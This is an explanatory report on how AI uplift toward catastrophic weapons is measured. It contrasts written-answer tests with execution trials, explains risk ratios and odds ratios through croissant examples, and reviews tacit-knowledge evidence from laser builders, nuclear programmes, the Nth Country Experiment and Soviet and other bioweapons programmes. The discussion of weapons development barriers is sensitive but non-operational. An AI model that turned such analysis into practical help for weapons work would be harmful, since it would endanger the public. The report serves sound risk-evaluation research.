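# Measuring AI uplift by written advice or by end-to-end execution

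## What uplift means and the two ways of measuring it

In the study of AI risk, uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they have an AI model, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. The task can be anything from writing software to drafting a legal brief. Researchers are especially interested in tasks that lead toward catastrophic weapons, above all biological ones, because they worry that a model could let an untrained person do what used to take a specialist. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to watching for that kind of help in their own models.

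Evaluators cannot ethically run the real experiment, so they measure a substitute. A written-answer test scores the answers, plans or troubleshooting advice that a model, or a person using it, writes. An execution test scores whether a person using the model, or an AI agent, completes the task. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The choice of test matters because trials have given conflicting results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices, meaning people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, did several times better with AI on biology questions they answered entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in the share of novices who completed a laboratory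 workflow.

### Compared with what?

"Uplift" has no single agreed meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses the term in connection with weapons but does not define the method. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next, which does not involve people.

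Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies, mostly randomised controlled trials in which chance decides who gets the AI. They define such a study as one that measures how much AI changes human performance on a task compared with what would have happened without it. Uplift can be zero or negative, and they call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not help.

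The size of the gain depends a lot on the comparison. Suppose 60 in 100 people who have never adjusted a bicycle's gears manage it with a chatbot. If only 20 in 100 manage it with no help, the chatbot adds 40 percentage points. If 50 in 100 manage it with a search engine and repair videos, the chatbot adds 10. If 90 in 100 manage it with a mechanic beside them, the chatbot is 30 points worse than the mechanic. All three comparisons are correct, but the one with no help overstates what the chatbot adds in practice, because almost anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. The comparison with a mechanic is relevant to a different worry, that a model could replace a teacher for people who could not find one or would not dare to ask.

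In studies of misuse, the control group usually has the internet but no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues use the same comparison when they define harmful capability uplift as the marginal gain over what people can already do with documents, search engines and ordinary software.

This control has become awkward to set up. Search engines now have AI built in, and AI models write some of what they find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes studies that try to hold the control group to "2023 level online resources". One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees remarked that cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, where the control patients probably cannot get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the control group's laptops and on the network.

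Limiting the control group to a frozen internet gives a clean comparison, but with a world that no longer exists. If evaluators instead compare each new model with a world that already contains last year's models, each increase can look small even as the total grows, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Neither choice is wrong, but an uplift figure means little unless evaluators state which control they used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for reporting uplift, with slots for the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the counterfactual and the period. Its drafters suspect that a claim overreaches if it does not fit the template.

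### Four rungs between an answer and a finished job

An evaluator can stop and measure at several points on the way from advice to result. Four of them make up a rough ladder:

1. A model answers questions alone.
2. A person with a model writes a plan.
3. A person with a model does the work.
4. An AI agent does the work.

The first two are written-answer tests and the last two are execution tests.

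Testing a model alone does not, strictly speaking, measure uplift, because no person takes part. The evaluator can compare the model's score with that of human experts on the same questions, and a high score shows that the model can give good advice. Whether a user would get that advice depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and practice to get a model to show what it can do. An industry expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that practitioners often saw participants use the AI less than expected. For example, some people may not realise that they can send a chatbot photographs of their work.

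Asking a person to write a plan with AI help deals with that problem, but the plan may not show whether the person could carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "real uplift" for AI that raises an untrained person's practical skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. They distinguish this from knowledge-based uplift, which might show only in what the person can describe. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* had little confidence in paper exercises as a proxy for realistic threats.

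Testing whether people can carry out a task comes closer to measuring the harm people fear, but it is still a proxy. In a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials, researchers must for safety replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. They usually have to pick a single route to the goal too, and a model that doesn't help with that route may help with another. The task also has to be the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that if most of the control group can finish it, the study cannot detect uplift even when it exists.

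When an agent carries out the task itself, the test again has no human user. In computer work there is little difference between writing and doing, since a program is text and running it shows whether it works. In a laboratory, the agent needs a robot or a person to do the physical work. In either case, the agent's success rate measures uplift only when compared with what the user could have managed without it.

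Vaccaro and colleagues recommend running three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on what the model gave them. They also propose a synergy ratio, which divides the score of person and model together by the better of their separate scores. A ratio below 1 means the pair did worse than its stronger member alone.

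### Know-how that people do not write down

The gap between a plan and a finished job is largely tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is unwritten or hard to put into words. People usually gain it by practice or from other people. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins splits it into relational, somatic and collective kinds. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses a similar division into weak, somatic and communal kinds.

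Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but usually doesn't, or that is hard to find. For example, a grandmother leaves out of her bread recipe that she always warms the bowl, because she has never imagined anyone using a cold one. Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". The expert is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear.

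Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people learn by doing, such as kneading dough until it feels right or staying upright on a bicycle. People still fall while learning to ride, even if a cyclist has explained balance to them at length.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its routines rather than to any one member. A restaurant kitchen can finish six dishes for one table at the same time, though no single cook could write out how. In a passage that the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) reproduced, Collins observes that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, while riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge because the rider has to know how other road users behave.

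The two schemes define that last kind differently. Collins means something as broad as a natural language, and he thinks nobody can foresee how to make it explicit. Jia and colleagues mean coordinated expertise, some of which may in principle turn out to be weak or somatic. On their reading, an AI model might eventually supply part of it.

Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, which makes them hard to separate in an experiment. A flat loaf, for example, does not show whether the baker lacked an unwritten tip or practised skill. The distinction still matters because a model that produces text can plausibly pass on the tip but not, directly, the skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay on AI and biological risk, makes the same argument that AI changes a great deal if the hard part is finding information, and less if it is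 physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

Jia and colleagues estimate that people pick up basic manual laboratory techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, but that learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years. They conclude that the term "tacit knowledge" groups low barriers with high ones. By contrast, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments give written knowledge too much weight and tacit knowledge too little.

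### Three ways to state a gain

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Three formulas are in common use:

- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

"Risk" here means the chance of success. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. The risk difference is the absolute gain in percentage points, and the risk ratio is the relative gain. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1.

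When the model helps, the odds ratio always exceeds the risk ratio. The gap is small when success is rare and large when it is common. Readers easily confuse the two. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4. Its headline figure of 4.16 times is printed with a confidence interval for an odds ratio and appears to be an odds ratio itself. Reading it as a ratio of success rates would overstate the gain by about a fifth.

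Vaccaro and colleagues propose U, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. If performance means the share who succeed, U is the risk ratio. They would also apply U to quality scores, which requires more care because a plan that scores four times as high is not four times as likely to work. Where nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study this warning can be false, because even if none of 20 control participants succeeds, the true unaided success rate could be as high as about 14%. The risk ratio also has a ceiling, which is 2 if half the control group succeeds.

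### The same plans, different croissants

How well people score on a written plan can differ from how well they do the job. Suppose that 1,000 people try to bake croissants. To succeed, each needs a sound plan (the right quantities, steps and timings) and the manual skill to fold cold butter into dough without tearing it. AI raises the share with a sound plan from 20% to 80%. Ten per cent have the manual skill. Judges who read only the plans will report that AI quadrupled the share of people with sound plans, a gain of 60 percentage points.

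If plan and skill are independent, meaning that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have the other, the success rate is the two shares multiplied together. Without AI it is 20% of 10%, or 2%, and with AI it is 80% of 10%, or 8%. This is again a fourfold gain, but the absolute gain is much smaller, with only 60 more successful bakers compared with 600 more sound plans.

But people who can fold the dough have probably baked before. If all 100 of them could already plan, the same 100 people succeed with or without AI. The other 600 who now have sound plans cannot carry them out. This overlap doesn't change the written score, but it means AI produces no real gain.

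Conversely, the 100 skilled people might be exactly the ones with no plan. If the AI gives each of them a sound one, the success rate rises from zero to 10%.

So far the AI has only helped with planning. Suppose it also looks at photographs of torn dough and explains what went wrong, and that this doubles the share of people with the manual skill from 10% to 20%. If plan and skill are independent, success rises eightfold, from 2% to 16%, so the fourfold gain measured on paper understates the uplift.

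| What the judges count | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4 | 16 |
| Croissants, if plan and skill are independent | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 | 4.3 |
| Croissants, if all skilled people could already plan | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1 | 1 |
| Croissants, if no skilled person could plan before | 0% | 10% | 10 points | Infinite | Infinite |
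| Croissants, if independent and AI doubles manual skill | 2% | 16% | 14 points | 8 | 9.3 |

In every croissant row, the success rate is the share of people with the skill multiplied by the share *of those skilled people* who have a sound plan. A written test measures the share of everyone in the sample who has a sound plan, which can be a very different number. A written score can therefore overstate or understate the effect on finished work, depending on who lacks the skill and who lacks a sound plan. In the eightfold case it does both, understating the relative gain (fourfold instead of eightfold) and overstating the absolute gain (60 percentage points instead of 14).

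The choice of participants therefore matters, because undergraduates may lack both a plan and the practical skills to carry it out, while working biologists may already have both. Researchers cannot recruit the would-be attackers they care about, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so they have to guess which of these those people lack.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows that a poor result on an easy test can "rule out" a dangerous capability, while a good result calls for more testing. This is sensible if the test covers every way the model might help. A test of planning alone would miss help that a model gives while someone carries out the task, such as looking at photographs of a baker's dough.

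The expected number of extra successes is the number of people who try multiplied by the risk difference, which is the absolute gain. A rise from one in a million to four in a million is fourfold, as is a rise from 20% to 80%, but the first yields three more successes per million attempts and the second yields 600,000. Three more successes would hardly matter for a harmless task such as baking croissants, but they may be serious for a weapon that could kill millions. An analyst who applies a trial's risk ratio, the relative gain, to the real world has to guess the starting rate, because nobody knows it for such a weapon.

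Low success rates also mean that execution tests need more participants. By the standard formula, a study needs about ten people in each group to have an 80% chance (called 80% statistical power) of detecting the rise in sound plans from 20% to 80%. It needs about 200 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in finished croissants from 2% to 8%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total, and a trial of that size would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the fourfold rise in croissants.

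## How skill passed between people in laboratories and nuclear weapons programmes

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against the idea that skilled people act by first consulting a rule in their heads. Choosing the right rule also takes skill, so each choice would require another rule, and nobody could ever begin. People must therefore be able to do some things skilfully without consulting a rule first.

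Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, expressed a related idea in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that Polanyi also had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and officials cannot direct working researchers if only those researchers hold the essential knowledge. Neither Ryle nor Polanyi measured how often people fail when they have only written instructions. Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s by following scientists who were trying to build a laser.

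### A laser that nobody built from papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser (short for transversely excited atmospheric pressure), which ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier gas lasers. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build one reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and identified seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. He checked the list with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searches of grant applications and citations, and found no laboratory he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

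The laser was well suited to studying how skill passes between people. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory already had, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned the skill, because the laser either worked or didn't.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports and unpublished drafts as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Even a visit was often not enough, and people went home, failed, and came back with more questions. Twice, scientists had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.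 Both attempts failed, although such a go-between might have done well on a written test about TEA lasers.

Scientists deliberately left some information out of their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. This looks open but still conceals information, because visitors do not know what to ask.

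In other cases the experts did not know what mattered. Collins gave an example much later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which does not show wire lengths, naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead came out too long.

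Experts also passed on wrong advice. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

All of this knowledge could easily have been printed, in instructions such as "keep this lead short" and "banister rail will do", so it is weak tacit knowledge in the terms of the previous section. An AI model trained only on the papers of 1971 would have had the same gaps as their readers, though it might have helped those readers work out why the laser failed. Collins concludes that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate, but his examples support a narrower conclusion,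 that the papers of the time were not enough.

Later papers were better, and one gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. A group at an American university set out to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

Collins warned that the laser case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and the scientists had not picked up the relevant skills in training. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, since one British and one French group had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. But he found something similar in a very different case. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire keeps vibrating, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust,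 and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

A task can also come to need less skill over time, as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine way of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. The TEA laser was already going the same way when Collins wrote. Two Canadian firms were manufacturing it, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

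### Judgement in the weapons laboratories

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether building nuclear weapons takes skills that exist only in people. Their 1995 paper, reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), disputes the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Textbook physics will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but if building a weapon also depends on such skills, they could be lost when the people who have them die.

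The physicists who planned the first American bomb expected the design to be easy once they had the fissile material (uranium or plutonium). In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical engineering problems that the physicists had taken for granted.

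MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The two interviewers had no security clearance, and the interviews covered how designers work rather than what they design. By then designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured power of an explosion came within 25% of it. Knowing which parts of a calculation to trust took judgement. One designer had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

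New nuclear weapons designers learned by working beside senior ones. Interviewees said that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the United States had about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. Colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production, so judgement was partly collective.

The interviewees had a reason to stress judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks more dangerous if designers need tests to keep their skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. Their agreement strengthens the evidence, although all of them worked for the same few institutions. The Institute for Advanced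 Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* reports that senior managers at the laboratories later said confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement, but these managers belong to the same institutions. The interviewees had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons, and a simpler one may need less judgement.

### Later programmes had to learn again

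In MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology of the better-documented nuclear weapons programmes, countries that started later took longer to finish. If written knowledge were enough, they should have taken less time.

| Programme | Work began | First test | Years taken | Included people from an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
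| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that this did not substantially reduce the experimental work. When he requested 70 people for the design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

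Besides documents, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped to write a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare the country from repeating the work done there. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, assumed fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon alone. The team also changed the design it had set out to copy.

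According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Governments seem to have understood the value of training. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful nuclear states often sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories early on and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. For example, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, a US national laboratory. This fits the idea that skill passes between people, although scientists who train abroad also bring home textbook knowledge.

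Two facts in the same history count against a strong version of the argument. The first tests of the later national programmes all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as counterevidence. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made the step faster than the Americans had, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

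They still conclude that the skill could be lost. After a gap of perhaps two generations, people would have the documents but nobody to learn from, and would have to reinvent much of the work. Something similar happened on a small scale during a voluntary pause in American testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained grew more confident in their computer predictions. One interviewee recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, the results showed that they had badly underestimated how some weapons changed with age. Anyone who judges plans without seeing them carried out runs the same risk of becoming more confident with no results to check against.

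MacKenzie and Spinardi think that reinventing nuclear weapons would be easier than inventing them was, because people would know it was possible and some of the skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional military work. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials and institutions.

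### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the American weapons programme. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could do the same. Robert Selden joined the project in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

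According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use open literature and unclassified computing help. They could communicate with the committee that monitored them only in writing, so that nobody gave anything away through facial expressions. The isolation was not perfect, since their report listed possible security leaks both at the laboratory and in the open literature. The organisers expected the work to take a year, but it took three.

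It ended in 1967 with a paper design and a "hypothetical test". The organisers had excluded engineering and fabrication from the start. The report assumed that the country would have the necessary factories, and estimated that making the plutonium would cost about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it.

The public still cannot tell whether the design would have worked, because government reviewers removed most of the technical content before releasing the report. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department announcement also called the design workable. However, the report includes a critique by two laboratory scientists, whose calculations disagreed with the physicists' and who thought the physicists were too confident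 in the expected yield. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that nobody can say for sure that the design was a flop, but that there is no evidence it was a success. He thinks the critique suggests that the physicists were overconfident, and he guesses that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. He considers it unwarranted, if not misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicists inferred that they had succeeded partly from how "stunned" civilian officials were and how unsurprised the scientists were.

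People who think that information is the main barrier can point out that three newcomers got as far as a serious design using a library, without experience of weapons work or the kind of apprenticeship that MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers described. People who stress tacit knowledge can reply that designing a weapon is different from building one, and that experienced designers had to judge whether this design was any good. Frank said that understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

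In this report's terms, the experiment was a written-answer test without AI, and the public has never seen the full assessment of the answers. It is good evidence that very able physicists could make a lot of progress on paper, but it provides almost no evidence about the work that Los Alamos had underestimated, because the rules excluded that work.

### How much of the delay was skill?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology does not settle the matter either, because building a bomb takes much more than skill. Suppose a restaurant's premises take nine months to build, its cooks take five months to train, and the building work and training start on the same day. The restaurant opens after nine months. Hiring trained cooks would not make it open any sooner, and someone who knew only the opening date could not tell how long the training took.

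Every national programme had to produce fissile material, build an industry and design a weapon, often at the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the time spent producing material can't be separated in the historical record from the time spent designing the weapon, so they decline to estimate how long design takes by itself. They add that urgency, money, equipment and existing skills all affect how long it takes.

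Comparing Britain with the Soviet Union shows why it is hard to judge the effect of personal experience from how long a weapons programme took. Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb, while the Soviet team had only documents. A simple theory of tacit knowledge therefore predicts that Britain would finish first, but it took a year longer. However, Stalin gave the Soviet programme top priority, whereas Britain had fewer resources for making fissile material, and other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff. The extra year therefore does not show that personal experience was useless. For the same reason, the fact that both countries took longer than the United States does not show that missing skill held them up.

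Iraq is a similar case. It began its programme in the mid-1970s, collected a great deal of published knowledge and bought much modern equipment, but had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that the programme's weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel". But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed Iraq towards a harder way of making fissile material. Either problem could have caused a long delay.

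Cases in which a team already had the material are more useful. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to the American stockpile and to Los Alamos's written results. Its first two tests, in 1953, were failures, its third was a disappointment, and it had no success until 1955. A shortage of material or documents cannot explain this, but ambition might. The new laboratory had chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done, and even experienced designers can fail with something new.

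Pakistan may be a better example. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China supplied it with blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and he judges that this did little to speed up the work. If the reports are accurate, material and a design together were not enough, though nobody outside the programme can be sure of that or of what else was holding it back.

Even where knowledge was the obstacle, it was not necessarily tacit. The British had to repeat experiments because they had left the detailed numerical results in America, so written records would have solved that problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the missing ingredient might have been written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, though they think the history suggests otherwise. Teams may also have repeated some work out of caution, since a team working from stolen or remembered documents has good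 reason to check them.

The laser study gives much clearer evidence about the effect of missing knowledge, because the laboratories had the money and the parts, and the task was small enough for a few people. When a group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and it failed, the group lacked little except knowledge. However, building a £2,000 laser is very different from running a weapons programme. Computing papers also leave out details, but when AI agents try to rebuild software from them, a failed attempt usually takes much less time than it does with a laser.

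Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, meaning that programmes without it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This conclusion is reasonable for the countries that eventually succeeded, but it is harder to say whether it holds for everyone who might try, because those countries are not a fair sample of that wider group.

### The programmes missing from the list

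MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology includes only successful programmes that outsiders know about. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it can hide the effect a researcher is looking for.

In a hypothetical example, twenty programmes have the same money and materials, but only ten have skilled staff. Those ten all succeed in five years. Of the other ten, three succeed after seven years and seven give up. The lack of skill cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, but a historian who studies only the thirteen successes will conclude that it delays success by two years.

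Money makes the problem worse, because a state with few skilled people may still succeed if it can pay for years of trial and error. The list of successes will therefore tend to include unskilled programmes that were unusually rich, and these make skill look less important than it would be for a group with an ordinary budget.

The list may also overstate the skill needed to build a bomb. Nearly all of these programmes were large state projects, and the well-documented ones treated their first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. They may have needed more skill than someone who wanted only a single crude device. To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would need to compare programmes with similar materials and organisation but different levels of experience, including programmes that failed. Some failed biological weapons programmes are documented, but there is no example of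 the most worrying nuclear case, a small group that obtains fissile material and takes short cuts. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, nobody was known to have tried it.

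## Biological weapons programmes and the dispute over what they show

MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology lists only nuclear programmes that succeeded, but research on biological weapons also covers programmes that failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) compared the programmes of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan.

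Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenges the belief that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make. Unlike a nuclear programme, a biological one can start without uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can produce, and many analysts assumed that the rest would be easy too. She argues that the hard part comes later. Living organisms change and are sensitive to handling, so people need skill at every stage, and they develop it only in the right working conditions. Some of these conditions are internal to the programme, such as how managers organise the work and whether colleagues talk to each other. Others are external, such as foreign help, money and the interest of political leaders.

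By her figures, even the best-funded programmes got little for their money.

| Programme | Time and money | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Several weapons using long-known agents, none using engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, but no missiles to carry the agents |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
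| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | No working weapon |

Whether these programmes failed depends on what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. In a debate about her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), she said that the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded by this definition, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the weapons, and that the other three programmes did not.

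### A Soviet weapon at a new plant

The clearest evidence about skill comes from a transfer within the Soviet programme, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The plant's staff received extensive protocols and samples, but they could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments. It took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original. Another plant had similar trouble when a smallpox weapon was transferred to it.

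This is the nearest biological equivalent to Collins's laser. The staff had documents, samples and a government that wanted results, so a lack of these cannot easily explain the delay. The visitors may have brought practised skill, shared routines, or facts that nobody had written down, but it is harder to say which. In such a secretive system, the institute may even have left facts out of the documents on purpose. Someone on the telephone, or perhaps a good AI model, could have supplied missing facts but not practised skill.

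The three years of adaptation are a separate problem, because the visitors had never made the weapon at Stepnogorsk and did not know what would work there either. No document could have contained that knowledge, so the staff had to find it out by experiment. An adviser might have helped them choose better experiments, but the staff would still have had to run them.

Elsewhere in the Soviet programme, the main problems were secrecy and management. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016) reviews the book's evidence. Scientists had little contact with each other, even inside their own laboratories, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported on their progress. Some felt pressure to falsify results, and others followed orders they knew would fail. Results improved when the government relaxed the rules and let scientists talk more openly. This is useful evidence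 that secrecy did harm, because the programme stayed the same while the rules changed. But the government relaxed the rules only when it especially wanted an innovation or more production, and it may have given those projects other help.

The programme's many problems make it difficult to learn much about any one of them. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, wondered how the programme "ever produced anything useful at all". He pointed out that this made it a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Its scientists spent two decades on engineered agents without producing a weapon, but they might have failed at almost anything under those conditions.

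Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists room to avoid Moscow's interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed. She credited a few facility directors and politicians who found ways round the system, and said fragmentation kept their successes from spreading. Both explanations fit the outcome, and choosing between them would require detailed comparisons between facilities.

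The two also disagreed about a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. Hymans argued that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, and he found it worrying that the book treats the Soviet Union as still struggling to make a proper anthrax weapon years later. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She is right that an army needs more than an agent, because it wants a weapon that is predictable, stores well and spares its own troops. But someone who only wants to kill many people may not care about any of that, so a history of disappointing military programmes can overstate how hard it is to cause a catastrophe.

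### Management in the United States and Iraq

The American programme began with similar secrecy but later became much more open. According to Nolan, its scientists talked routinely with each other and with outside academics, which helped them learn and adapt. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames its modest results on low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. The programme also had nobody like General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the first atomic bomb and maintained its political support, so funding was unreliable and projects stopped and started.

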